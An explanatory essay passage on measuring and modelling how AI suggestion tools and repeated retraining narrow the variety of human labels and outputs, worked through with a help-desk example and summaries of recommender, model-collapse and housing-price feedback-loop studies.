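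Free tags also overlap in meaning. If a tool steers everyone from "sundown" and "dusk" to "sunset", the effective number falls even though little information is lost. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) develops effective numbers that count similar types as less than fully distinct, but someone has to decide how similar two labels are. Van Dam objects that the choice of similarity measure is ad hoc, and that comparing types two at a time can't show whether they all share one feature or different pairs share different features. For four help-desk categories, the plain effective number is good enough.

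### Agreement corrected for chance

Many teams already monitor how often two people give the same case the same label. Raw agreement is a poor guide when one label dominates, because people who barely look will still agree most of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two people would reach if each kept their usual mix of labels but assigned them without regard to the case. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared how 7,763 failures in AI product recommendations divided into stages for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The stages matched 95.1% of the time. But more than 96% of the failures on each side belonged to the first stage, so chance alone would have produced 93.0% agreement, and kappa was only 0.29.

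Medical statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It can arise because one outcome is truly common or, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, because at least one rater tends to favour it. Suggestions can produce that tendency. For several raters, *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends checking each category's contribution to kappa, since a single total can hide the problem.

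In the ambiguous batch, kappa cancels out the effect of suggestions. If two agents label every ticket and rely on the tool independently, their agreement rises from 36.5% to 65.8%, but chance agreement rises by the same amount, so kappa is 0 both before and after.

It stops working once the tickets differ. Suppose half of them now read roughly "Your app is down again and I want out", and agents who saw no suggestion would file 5% of these under billing and 50% under cancellation, the reverse of the proportions for the other half. The tool suggests cancellation for these tickets and billing for the others, and reliance is 0.6 for both kinds.

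| | Unprompted | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.365 | 0.658 |
| Chance agreement | 0.253 | 0.352 |
| Kappa | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Effective number, each kind of ticket | 3.13 | 1.97 |
| Effective number, all tickets pooled | 3.98 | 3.20 |

Kappa triples, which a manager would probably read as better labelling. The pooled effective number drops by only 20%, because the two kinds of ticket converge towards different labels as they lose variety. An audit should therefore group similar tickets, compute the loss within each group and then average the results.

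Agreement between people and the model can mislead in a similar way. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), 124 people judged whether news articles leaned left, centre or right, then judged them again after seeing a GPT model's answer and explanation. The share of judgements matching the model's answer rose from 63.4% to 68.3% among people who saw a one-sentence explanation, and from 59.1% to 75.3% among those who saw a longer one. The model's answers matched the reference labels for only about half of the articles, so closer agreement with it is weak evidence of better judgement, although those labels came from the publisher's general leaning and are debatable for any one article.

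Agreement between people can also rise for harmless reasons. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025) had 18 people mark and label events in ambiguous surveillance-style videos, each doing five videos with a model's proposals and five without. With the proposals, a chance-adjusted agreement score rose from 0.62 to 0.67, but the entropy of the event labels hardly changed, from 1.18 to 1.17. The timing converged more, with the spread in where people placed the end of the same event falling from 2.10 to 1.21. Most people would be happy to lose that kind of variation. Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that the study is too small to rule out a modest loss of minority labels, but its results are a good reason to measure each part of a label separately.

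### Variety within one user and between users

A mix of labels can be varied because each person uses many labels or because different people use different ones. Van Dam gives the formula for separating the two, which comes from ecologists who compare plots in a forest. It averages the entropy of each person's labels, weighting people by how many labels they gave, and converts that average into an effective number, which is the variety *within* users. Dividing the effective number for everyone pooled together by the variety within users gives the variety *between* users, which is 1 when everyone has the same mix and larger when their mixes differ.

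Suppose two agents handle equal numbers of similar tickets. Without suggestions, the first files 70% under billing and 30% under account access, and the second does the reverse. The next table shows three ways a tool might make suggestions, each with a reliance of 0.6.

| Suggestion | Within agents | Between agents | Everyone pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.00 |
| "Billing" for everyone | 1.62 | 1.02 | 1.65 |
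| Each agent's own favourite | 1.44 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| One of the two at random | 1.97 | 1.01 | 2.00 |

Personalised suggestions make each agent's labels less varied and the two agents less alike, while random suggestions make each agent's labels more varied and the two agents almost identical. The pooled figure is 2.00 in both cases, the same as with no tool, so neither change can be detected from the overall mix alone.

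*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) makes the same split for numerical data, representing each item's genre as a number on a line. It measures variety between users as the variance of their average genres, and variety within users as the average of each user's own variance. The same measures would work for star ratings.

They then simulated 1,000 users who each consumed one item a round for 100 rounds. Each user had a favourite point on the genre line and wanted items that were good and close to it, but could only guess at an item's quality and genre. The system could add a signal to help them choose. Four baselines gave no signal, the true genre, the true quality, or both. Three realistic recommenders based the signal on past consumption, such as how often people had already chosen an item.

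The realistic recommenders greatly reduced variety between users and barely changed variety within them. Most users had tastes near the middle of the line, so items near the middle became popular, and the recommenders then pushed them to everyone. Although the average variety within users was stable, users with mainstream tastes consumed a narrower range, while users with unusual tastes consumed a wider one because the system drew them towards popular items.

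Anwar and colleagues define the "filter bubble effect" as variety between users divided by variety within users. By this measure the realistic recommenders weakened filter bubbles, but the ratio fell because users converged. It can also fall because each user's variety increases, so it is better to report the two numbers than their ratio.

The simulated users have fixed tastes and differ along a single dimension, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to any real product. The example does show that there are at least two ways to measure whether labels are becoming less varied, and that they can lead to opposite conclusions.

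### The diversity paradox

Some studies have found that recommendations make each person's consumption more varied but everyone's combined consumption less varied, which researchers call the *diversity paradox*. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, tested this by simulating a complete feedback loop on two real datasets, one of Amazon purchases (1,021 users and 1,448 items) and one of music listening on Last.fm (366 users and 9,254 artists).

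The researchers trained eight different recommenders on the first months of real data. They then simulated two years of daily choices, retraining the recommender every month on the choices so far. For each choice, a user followed the system with a fixed probability, the *adoption rate*, and picked from the system's top 20 items. Otherwise the user chose independently from a set of 40% generally popular items, 40% personal favourites and 20% items new to them. The adoption rates were 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and the researchers ran every combination five times.

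They measured concentration with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when all items have equal counts and approaches 1 when one item has nearly everything:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ| / (2*d*² *w̄*)

Here *w*ᵢ is the count for item *i*, *d* is the number of items and *w̄* is the average count. The measure rises from 0.375 to 0.60 on the help-desk mixes. They measured similarity between users with the *Jaccard index*, the number of items two users share divided by the number that either has consumed.

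At the end of the two years, higher adoption was associated with more even individual consumption, strongly in music and mildly in retail. In retail, collective concentration generally rose with adoption. With the SpectralCF recommender, the collective Gini rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Similarity between users more than doubled under three of the recommenders. In music, collective concentration changed little and similarity rose by at most about 15%. The paradox therefore appears in the retail data but does not hold generally.

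When the researchers followed each adoption rate over time, however, the Gini for individuals rose throughout the two years at every rate, in both datasets. Each person's consumption became steadily less even, and higher adoption mainly gave users a more even starting point. For example, suppose the Gini goes from 0.50 to 0.60 with low adoption and from 0.30 to 0.40 with high adoption. Recommendations look beneficial if we compare only the end points, even though consumption becomes less even over time at both rates.

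Barlacchi and colleagues' conclusion that the gain in individual diversity is illusory seems too strong. Their adoption rates include zero, and they report the decline in individual diversity at every rate, so it must also occur when users ignore the recommender completely. This makes sense, since the simulated users choose mostly among popular items and their own past favourites. The effect of the recommendations is the difference between runs with and without them in the same month, and by that comparison individual consumption was more even with recommendations.

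A low individual Gini does not show that a person's consumption is varied, because it counts only items the person has already consumed. An agent who files every ticket under billing uses one label and so has a Gini of 0, the same as an agent who uses all four categories equally. The effective number of labels would be 1 for the first agent and 4 for the second. Barlacchi and colleagues notice a version of this problem with the Gini when they run SpectralCF on the music data, where listeners spread their attention more evenly over much the same artists and did not explore new ones.

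### The reference sample

Unlike a simulation, a help desk can't be rerun without recommendations, but it can withhold the suggestion from a random set of tickets and use their labels to estimate the mix staff would choose unprompted.

The idea has a close parallel in medicine, where hospitals use risk scores to decide whom to treat. Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. If doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, fewer of those women fall ill, and a new score trained on the results will underestimate their risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposed withholding the score for some patients in each period and training on their data. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) worked out the method in detail in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. They stress that the holdout group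 has to be created deliberately, and that patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute. Likewise, tickets on which agents overrode the suggestion aren't a reference sample, because those agents had seen the suggestion and it was more often wrong than usual.

For the help desk, the procedure is as follows.

1. When a ticket arrives, the software draws a random number and withholds the suggestion from, say, one ticket in ten. It does this before any agent opens the ticket, so that nobody can choose which tickets go without.
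2. The model still makes its prediction for the withheld tickets, and the log stores it out of sight. Besides the usual provenance, each row records whether the agent saw the prediction, who the agent was and when the label was given.
3. At the end of the week, the auditor compares assisted and unassisted labels from that same week, within groups of similar tickets.
4. The auditor reports the difference with a confidence interval.

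Suppose 4,000 ambiguous tickets arrive in a week and the software withholds the suggestion from 400. Agents file 200 of the 400 under billing (50%) and 2,880 of the other 3,600 (80%). The difference is 30 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 3,600) ≈ 0.026

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 25 to 35 points. The effective number is 37% lower, and the same approach gives an interval of about 33% to 41%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. With only 40 withheld tickets, the interval for billing would run from 14 to 46 points, and collecting more assisted labels would hardly narrow it.

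These intervals assume that every ticket is independent, but one agent's labels tend to resemble each other. Gutiérrez and colleagues had the same problem with repeated labels from the same people and videos, and treated tests that ignore it as descriptive only. A help desk can handle it by *bootstrapping* over agents. The auditor draws a new set of agents at random, with repeats allowed, recalculates the measure from all their tickets, and repeats this about a thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results, and it will usually be wider than the simple one.

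When suggestions are withheld from randomly chosen tickets, an agent who sees them on nine tickets out of ten may pick up the model's habits and apply them to the tenth. The unprompted labels will then have lost some variety too, and the comparison will understate the loss. Withholding suggestions from whole teams would avoid this, but a help desk has few teams, and they may differ for other reasons. Agents must also handle the withheld tickets without the tool's help for as long as the measurement continues.

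### Mistakes a reference sample prevents

Comparing today's log with labels from before the tool existed can misstate the tool's effect, because the tickets may also have changed. Suppose the old mix was 50/30/15/5, and a price rise then brought in many billing complaints, so that agents would now choose 70/18/9/3 without suggestions. If the log shows 80/12/6/2, the before-and-after comparison gives a total variation distance of 0.30, but the suggestions caused only 0.10 of it. The comparison can also underestimate the effect, for example if a run of outages adds variety while the suggestions are removing it.

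Even in a fair comparison, a small sample tends to miss rare labels, so entropy calculated directly from its counts is too low on average. Arora and colleagues describe the *Miller–Madow correction*, which adds (K − 1)/(2N) *nats* to the entropy, where K is the number of labels and N is the sample size. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.) With four categories and 400 tickets, the correction is negligible. With 30 tickets it is 0.05 nats, and omitting it lowers the effective number from 3.13 to about 2.98. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) calculates that the correction can reach 0.4 nats with five labels per case.

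Because the reference sample is much smaller than the assisted one, its entropy is underestimated more, and the loss looks smaller than it is. Total variation distance overstates the difference, because even two samples from the same mix rarely match exactly. With 40 reference tickets, it would average about 0.10 even if suggestions had no effect. To check for this, the auditor can randomly shuffle the "assisted" and "unassisted" tags many times and see how large a distance arises by chance.

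The choice of correction matters more when there are many possible labels. When Arora and colleagues repeated a study of how nouns' grammatical gender relates to the adjectives used with them, a better entropy estimator nearly halved the measured effect. They found that Chao and Shen's estimator works best when data are very scarce, and that one by Nemenman and colleagues works better as the data grow.

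An acceptance rate can rise without the model becoming more accurate, because agents may rely on its suggestions more. Suppose agents accept 70% of suggestions in March and 80% in June. In the ambiguous batch, an unchanged model would produce the same figures if reliance rose from 0.4 to 0.6. Heavier reliance may even go with worse labels, since the workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment who were most favourable to AI let more of its errors through. The hidden predictions on withheld tickets show whether the model has improved. If its top choice matched the agents' unprompted labels 50% of the time in both months, it hasn't, and the extra ten points of acceptance came from heavier reliance.

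## Working out how far the narrowing goes over repeated retraining

A reference sample shows how much variety the current log has lost, but not whether the next retraining round will remove more. The ambiguous help-desk batch, whose unprompted mix is 50/30/15/5, is simple enough to work through by hand. If each new model learns the mix in its training data perfectly, the outcome depends mostly on how the tool picks its suggestions and which labels the engineers keep.

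### Always suggesting the commonest label (case A)

Suppose the tool always suggests the most common label, 60% of recorded labels follow the suggestion, and engineers train the next model on every label, including corrections. The first log then has the same 80/12/6/2 percent mix as before.

The next model learns that mix. Billing is still the most common label, so the tool suggests it for every ticket, and the agents who judge for themselves split 50/30/15/5 again. The second log and all later ones are therefore 80/12/6/2. All the narrowing happens in the first round because the suggestion depends only on which label is most common, not on the size of its lead.

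The size of that one drop depends on reliance. At 90% reliance, billing makes up 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of the log, and the other three labels make up 3%, 1.5% and 0.5%. The effective number of labels is then 1.28, compared with 1.97 at 60% reliance and 3.13 with no tool.

A stable mix can still be a bad one, because the leading label becomes very hard to displace. For another label to overtake billing in the log, its unprompted share must exceed billing's by more than *a*/(1 − *a*). At 40% reliance, that is 67 percentage points. At 50% or above, the gap would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. Suppose the login page breaks, and agents would now file 90% of these tickets under account access and 5% under billing. At 60% reliance, the log would still show 62% billing and 36% account access, and the next model would keep suggesting billing. Real agents would probably notice the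 bad suggestions and rely on the tool less, but retraining alone would not correct the problem.

### Random suggestions, with all labels kept (case B)

Now suppose the tool draws each suggestion at random in proportion to past labels, so it suggests billing for half the tickets and cancellation for one in twenty. Reliance is still 60% and engineers still keep every label. If billing's share of the last log was *q*, its expected share of the next one is

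0.6*q* + 0.4 × 0.5

Starting from *q* = 0.5, this gives 0.5 again. The same holds for the other three labels, so there is no expected loss.

The actual shares still vary, because every log is a finite sample. With 1,000 tickets a round, chance typically moves billing's share by about 1.6 points, and the next model learns that error. But only 60% of the error returns through the suggestions, so each error shrinks over later rounds. Over many rounds, billing's share typically strays about 2 points from 50%. An existing skew would shrink in the same way. If a desk that had reached 80% billing switched to random suggestions, billing's share would go to 68%, 61% and 56% over the next three rounds.

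With 100% reliance, nothing returns the label shares to their original values, so they drift at random until one label makes up all the data. On average, the chance that two randomly chosen labels differ falls by a fraction 1/*N* each round, where *N* is the number of labels per round. Halving that chance takes about 700 rounds when *N* is 1,000, but only about 34 when *N* is 50.

This result assumes that agents are as likely to follow a cancellation suggestion as a billing one. If they followed 60% of billing suggestions but 30% of the others, billing's share would rise from 50% and settle at about 64%. Random suggestions can therefore still narrow the mix when people accept the usual answer more readily than others.

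### Training only on accepted suggestions (case C)

Suppose the tool still draws its suggestions at random, but engineers train each model only on the suggestions that agents accepted in the latest round. Setting reliance to zero isolates the effect of this filter, because agents then make up their own minds and accept a suggestion only when it matches their choice.

In the first round, the tool suggests billing for 500 of 1,000 tickets, and agents accept half of those suggestions (250). They accept 30% of the 300 account-access suggestions (90), 15% of the 150 technical-fault suggestions (22.5) and 5% of the 50 cancellation suggestions (2.5). Billing makes up 68% of the 365 accepted suggestions, so the next model suggests it for 68% of tickets, and agents again accept half of those.

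| Retraining round | Billing | Account access | Technical fault | Cancellation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 3.13 |
| 1 | 68% | 25% | 6% | 0.7% | 2.25 |
| 2 | 80% | 17% | 2% | 0.1% | 1.77 |
| 3 | 88% | 11% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 1.49 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1.02 |

Each round multiplies every label's share by that label's acceptance rate and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After *t* rounds, a label's share is proportional to its unprompted share raised to the power *t* + 1. Billing starts with 1.7 times as many labels as account access, and this ratio grows by the same factor every round, to 2.8 after the first round, 4.6 after the second and 7.7 after the third.

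The agents keep their opinions and answer independently and honestly throughout. The split in the full log, including the corrections, stays at 50/30/15/5, and only the training file narrows. The acceptance rate rises from 36.5% to 43%, 46% and 47% on its way to 50%, which would look like an improving model on a dashboard.

When a team discards corrections, careless agents slow the narrowing, because someone who accepts every suggestion favours no label. At 60% reliance, the acceptance rates are much closer together, at 80%, 72%, 66% and 62%. Billing's share then rises from 50% to 54%, 57% and 61% over the first three rounds, and takes ten rounds to reach 79%.

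*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result for models that generate images. A user sees *K* candidate images and picks image x with probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) measures how much people like x. The next model trains only on the picks. When *K* is large, each image's new share is its old share times e^r(x), divided by the average of e^r(x). This is the help-desk rule with e^r(x) in place of the acceptance rate.

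The average of e^r(x) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. It stops rising only when the variance is gone and the model produces nothing but the best-liked images. The number of candidates, *K*, limits the speed, since an image's share can grow at most *K*-fold in one round. This kind of training data already exists. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four candidates for each request, and the JourneyDB dataset consists of images that Midjourney users chose to enlarge.

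The proof assumes that tastes are fixed and that each model reproduces its training data exactly. Ferbach and colleagues also showed that adding some real data in every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the original distribution, though it still over-represents the favourites.

### A limit on how much bias can build up

A real model falls somewhere between always suggesting the most common label and sampling labels in proportion to their past frequency. Taori and Hashimoto measure where it falls with a property they call *uniform faithfulness*. They choose a statistic, such as the share of labels that are billing, and compare its value in the model's predictions with its value in the training data. A training method is faithful to within δ if the two values differ by at most δ on average, whatever labels the training data contain.

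They prove that if each round adds *m* human labels and *k* model labels, the gap between the model's statistic and the human one never exceeds

(*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ

on average, however many rounds follow.

The formula also follows from the help-desk reasoning. Each retraining introduces a new error of up to δ. A share *a* = *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the previous error comes back through the model's labels, a share *a*² of the one before that, and so on. The total is at most δ(1 + *a* + *a*² + …) = δ/(1 − *a*). At 60% reliance, errors can grow to 2.5 times their original size, so the suggestions of a model faithful to within 2 points can end up 5 points off. At 90% reliance, errors can grow to ten times their original size, and the same model's suggestions can end up 20 points off.

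The bound is useless for the tool that always suggests the most common label. After training on data where 50% of the labels are billing, the tool suggests billing every time, so δ is at least 0.5 and the bound is at least 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, even though no share can be wrong by more than 1. For the tool that samples, δ is close to zero and so is the bound.

The theorem requires that δ does not grow as the dataset grows and that the mix of cases stays the same. It also assumes that each round's dataset is a fresh draw, though Taori and Hashimoto expect this to make little difference in large samples. The *m* human labels must follow the same distribution as labels from before the tool existed, which is the hardest condition for a help desk to meet. If every agent's answer drifts a little towards the suggestion, no such labels exist and *m* is zero. The bound also doesn't apply if engineers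 keep only accepted suggestions, because the procedure adds every new label to the dataset.

We can't tell how faithful a model is from its display rule alone. Earlier work found that classifiers trained until they fit every training example can behave like samplers, even though they always output their top answer. Tickets that an agent would consider equivalent still differ in small ways, so a model that has memorised its training labels may suggest billing for about half of them and account access for about 30%. It is still a conjecture that this happens generally. A team can check its own tool by comparing the suggestions for a group of similar tickets with the training labels for that group. If 50% of the labels are billing but 100% of the suggestions are, the tool is in case A.

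Taori and Hashimoto's experiments broadly agreed with the theorem. Bias stayed stable in a simple image-classification task. In a task of labelling who does what in a photograph, δ was large from the start and gender bias rose quickly. In text generation, models that sampled their output were much more stable than models that searched for the most probable text.

### Errors that appear to vanish

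In case A, the model's suggestion matches 80% of the recorded labels but only 50% of what agents would say unprompted. With 90% reliance, it matches 95% of the recorded labels. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, studied how far the narrowing can go when a model predicts a number, such as a price or a rating.

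They follow the distribution of the model's errors, meaning the gaps between recorded values and predictions, from one step to the next. Their main theorem applies when a fixed curve bounds this distribution from above after stretching or squeezing by a factor ψₜ at step *t*:

fₜ(x) ≤ ψₜ · |g(ψₜx)|

If ψₜ grows without limit, the error distribution concentrates at zero, so the model's errors appear to vanish. If ψₜ shrinks to zero, the errors spread out without limit. If ψₜ settles at a positive constant, the distribution may stop changing.

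As with preference pollution, the system only appears accurate. If every viewer leaves the displayed rating in place, the gap between displayed and submitted ratings is zero, whatever they thought of the film.

The theorem does not show that any particular product satisfies its condition. Veprikov and colleagues tested the theorem with linear regression on two artificial datasets of 2,000 items. At each step they replaced one recorded value with either the model's prediction plus random noise, with a probability called *usage*, or the original value. A second setting, *adherence*, scaled the noise relative to the model's own error, so lower adherence meant that users followed the prediction more closely.

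With usage 1 and adherence 0, every user copied the prediction and the errors shrank towards zero. With usage 1 and adherence 3, users' responses scattered widely around the prediction, the next model learned from them, and the errors grew. With usage 0.1 and adherence 0.9, little changed. Most other combinations led to one of the first two outcomes. The simulated users are crude, though, since each either copies the prediction with noise or ignores it.

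### When everyone's output goes through the tool

The narrowing stops in cases A and B because 40% of labels always come from people who judge for themselves. With a writing assistant there may be no such group, since everyone starts from the AI's draft. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) modelled this situation in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*.

Each user has a preferred output, represented by a point on a line, such as how left-leaning or right-leaning a journalist wants an article to be. The AI knows how preferences are distributed, and its default output is the average. A user can steer it with instructions, which take effort, and more precise instructions take more. The AI then returns

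*w* × (what the instructions indicate) + (1 − *w*) × (the default), where *w* = σ_A²/(σ_A² + σ_U²)

Here σ_A² is the variance of preferences in the AI's training data and σ_U² is the noise in the instructions. The user minimises the squared gap between the output and their preference plus the cost of their effort. They can instead do the work alone at a fixed cost, Γ, and get exactly what they want.

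People with common preferences accept the AI's default output. People with less common ones give it instructions, and those with the most unusual preferences work without it. The people whose output ends up furthest from what they wanted have moderately unusual preferences, just close enough to the average that correcting the default isn't worth the effort. When everyone uses the AI, the outputs vary less than the preferences do, even though the AI makes no mistakes and every user acts rationally.

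The outputs then become the next AI's training data. This lowers σ_A², so a given instruction has less influence. An instruction with a noise variance of 1 gets a weight of 0.5 when σ_A² is 1, but only 0.2 when σ_A² falls to 0.25. Users have to work harder for the same result, and many settle for something closer to the default.

If nobody can opt out, the most unusual users determine how far the narrowing eventually goes. Castro and colleagues proved three results for symmetric, continuous distributions of preferences.

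- If preferences have a limit on both sides, every output becomes identical after a finite number of rounds. The most anyone can gain from giving instructions is the squared distance between their preference and the default. The effort needed to shift an increasingly narrow AI eventually costs more than that.
- If preferences have no limit but have a finite variance, some users always find instructions worthwhile, so the collapse is never complete at any particular round. The variety may still shrink towards zero. Castro and colleagues believe that it does for a normal distribution, but they have not proved it.
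- If very unusual preferences are common enough that the variance is infinite, the variance of the outputs stays infinite too.

The first result is the most relevant to ratings and most other recorded scales, because they have limits. In the simulations, the outputs gathered at the average, but they also formed clusters on either side of it, because the AI pulls an unusual user towards the nearest cluster of past outputs. The narrowing can therefore look like polarisation for a while.

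If users can work alone, the variance of the outputs never falls below some positive value, for a normal distribution of preferences and any finite Γ. As the AI's outputs narrow, the users with the most unusual preferences stop using it and work alone. Their outputs widen the next AI's training data, the AI becomes useful to them again, they return, and the cycle repeats.

The floor exists more generally as long as some people would rather do the work themselves than accept the default. For example, suppose preferences are spread evenly from −3 to 3 and the default is 0. Accepting the default brings a loss equal to the squared distance from a user's preference, and working alone brings a loss of 4. The third of users whose preferences are further than 2 from the default would then work alone, even if the AI were completely uniform. If everyone else accepted the default, the outputs would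 have a variance of 2.1, compared with 3 for the preferences. But if working alone brought a loss of 9 or more, nobody would do it and the outputs would collapse to the default.

So the effort of rejecting a suggestion determines both how much variety is lost in one round and whether any survives in the long run. A help desk raises Γ if it adds a menu and a typed explanation to every correction. Γ also rises if people lose the skill of working unaided, which Castro and colleagues mention as a way the floor could weaken.

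Making the AI easier to instruct also helps, but only if it happens soon enough. In the model, some ways of reducing the effort of instructing the AI over time restore the full variety of preferences. If preferences have limits, the effort can also fall too slowly, so that the outputs collapse, the AI stops responding to any instructions, and further reductions make no difference.

The model uses no data from real users, represents each preference as a single number, and assumes that users know how the AI will respond. Users' preferences are also fixed, but how much they rely on the AI can change.

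### When reliance rises with reported accuracy

Reliance can also rise because the loop makes the tool look better than it is. Malik and Manzoor (2023) modelled this in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, using the example of Zillow, an American property site that displays an estimated value, the Zestimate, for each home. Buyers and sellers see the estimate, and sale prices move towards it. Zillow then uses those prices both to train its algorithm and to measure the algorithm's accuracy.

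In the model, people combine the estimate with their own valuation according to how accurate each seems. Let the variance of their own errors be 1 and the advertised variance of the algorithm's errors be *v*. Reliance is then

*a* = 1/(1 + *v*)

Suppose *v* is 4 before anyone sees the estimates, which gives a reliance of 0.2. Sale prices now move 20% of the way towards the estimates. The gap between price and estimate shrinks to 80% of its former size, and its variance to 0.8² = 0.64 of what it was, so the advertised *v* falls to 2.56. Reliance rises to 0.28, the gap shrinks again, and the process settles at *a* = 0.5 and *v* = 1, although the estimates have not improved.

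If *v* starts at 2, reliance rises from 0.33 to 0.53, 0.69, 0.84 and on towards 1. When the starting *v* is below about 4, meaning that the algorithm's typical error is less than twice people's own, everybody ends up ignoring their own judgement. The advertised error is then zero, and prices no longer reflect what homes are worth to people. With a less accurate algorithm, reliance stops rising partway, because people trust it less to begin with. The algorithms that most deserve some trust at the start are therefore the most likely to end up being trusted too much.

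Malik and Manzoor estimated actual reliance from changes that Zillow made to its algorithm. When a displayed value rose by $10,000, the expected sale price rose by about $1,500, a reliance of 15%. By the model's formula, this would understate the variance of the algorithm's errors by about 28%, far short of a runaway loop. Zillow released a major update in June 2021. The average error fell from 4.36% in the three months before the update to 3.41% in the three months after, yet the range displayed around each estimate widened from 22.69% to 24.66%. This is consistent with the earlier ranges having been too narrow, but Malik and Manzoor acknowledge that it does not confirm their explanation.

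*Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, another study of the Zestimate, also finds a loop. Listing and selling outcomes respond to the estimate, and Zillow quickly updates the estimates for the home and its neighbours after a listing or sale. In its simulations, however, disturbances are short-lived. The two studies are compatible, because Malik and Manzoor's model also implies that most of a mistake in one home's estimate disappears at the next sale when reliance is 15%. Malik and Manzoor are concerned with the advertised accuracy, which can rise gradually while individual mistakes cancel out.

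A help desk could create the same loop by displaying the model's confidence. In case A, after the first round, the model's confidence in billing is 80% when the right figure is 50%. If the tool shows only the category, this error has no effect. If it shows the percentage, and reliance always equals the displayed confidence, billing's recorded share goes from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and 94%, and on towards 100%. If reliance is only 0.8 times the displayed confidence, the share stops at 83%. Whether the one-off drop in variation turns into a continuing decline depends on how strongly people respond to the displayed number, which a team could measure by varying that number.

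### When opinions move too

In the models so far, agents' unprompted opinions stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. As in Ferbach and colleagues' model, users choose among generated candidates and the next model trains on their choices. But after each round, users' preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the new model's typical output.

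When the model trains only on users' choices, the process can end at any single item. The users' favourite wins if preferences are fixed, but if preferences change, an item can win because of an early lead, since the model shows it more and users come to like what they see. Wei and colleagues call this *winner lock-in*. They prove that if enough of each round's training data comes from a fixed reference distribution instead, the process has only one possible end point, whatever its starting position.

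The proof requires a very large proportion of reference data, which depends on how sharply users distinguish between candidates (τ). At τ = 1, users' choices could supply at most about 0.3% of the training data, and at τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, less than one part in a billion. Wei and colleagues note that their constants describe a worst case, and their experiments suggest that the real requirement is far weaker.

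Those experiments started with an image generator that produced the ten classes of a standard dataset, CIFAR-10, in roughly equal numbers. Each round, the generator made 10,000 images, simulated users selected 5,000, and the researchers retrained the generator. When users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of the training data came from the original dataset, the classes stayed close to equal whether users initially preferred aeroplanes or cats.

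These results confirm the effect of training only on choices, but provide little evidence about the effect of changing preferences. The simulated users began with a strong favourite, and their preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the generator's output each round, so a model with fixed preferences would probably have collapsed in much the same way. Changing β mainly affected how fast the preferences moved.

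Small changes in opinion can still add up in the help desk. If agents' unprompted opinions in case A, with 60% reliance, move 10% of the way towards the mix in the log each round, billing's unprompted share rises from 50% to 53% after one round and 73% after ten. Its recorded share rises from 80% to 89% over the same ten rounds. Both shares continue towards 100%, so variation keeps shrinking slowly instead of dropping only once.

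As agents pick up the tool's labelling patterns, the reference sample increasingly understates the loss of variation. The gap between the billing shares in the log and the reference sample shrinks from 30 percentage points to 16 after ten rounds, even though the log's share is by then 39 points above what agents would have recorded before the tool arrived. A shrinking gap may mean that the tool's influence is fading or that agents have absorbed it. To tell which, the team would need to keep the earliest reference samples and occasionally ask new agents who have not used the tool to label the same tickets.

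### A check on real chat logs

Nearly all the results above come from derivations or simulations. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for the feedback loop in real use. They propose that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and learn them again in a more concentrated form.

Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model has one AI and many people, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person makes their own noisy observations and also listens to the AI, which averages what everyone tells it. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they unknowingly count their own opinions twice. If there are *n* people, the AI gives weight λ₁ to each person, and each person gives weight λ₂ to the AI, then everyone converges on the truth when *n*λ₁λ₂ is below 1 and becomes confident in a false value when it is above 1. With 100 people, weights just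 over 0.1 are enough to produce the false value, although Qiu and colleagues point out that people may give less weight to each individual as a group grows.

Their evidence came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 models through a public website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with general concepts near the root and specific ones as leaves. Their main measure of diversity is high when two randomly chosen concepts tend to be far apart in the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

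Qiu and colleagues tested whether diversity fell over the year. Among these value-laden concepts, it fell for GPT-4 users and rose for GPT-3.5-turbo users, and both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, it fell for both groups. When they instead removed only the messages that looked like automated use, diversity among GPT-3.5-turbo users rose again. They suggest people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but say this would not easily explain the difference in value-laden concepts. They also suggest people may have learned to use chatbots for a wider range of things.

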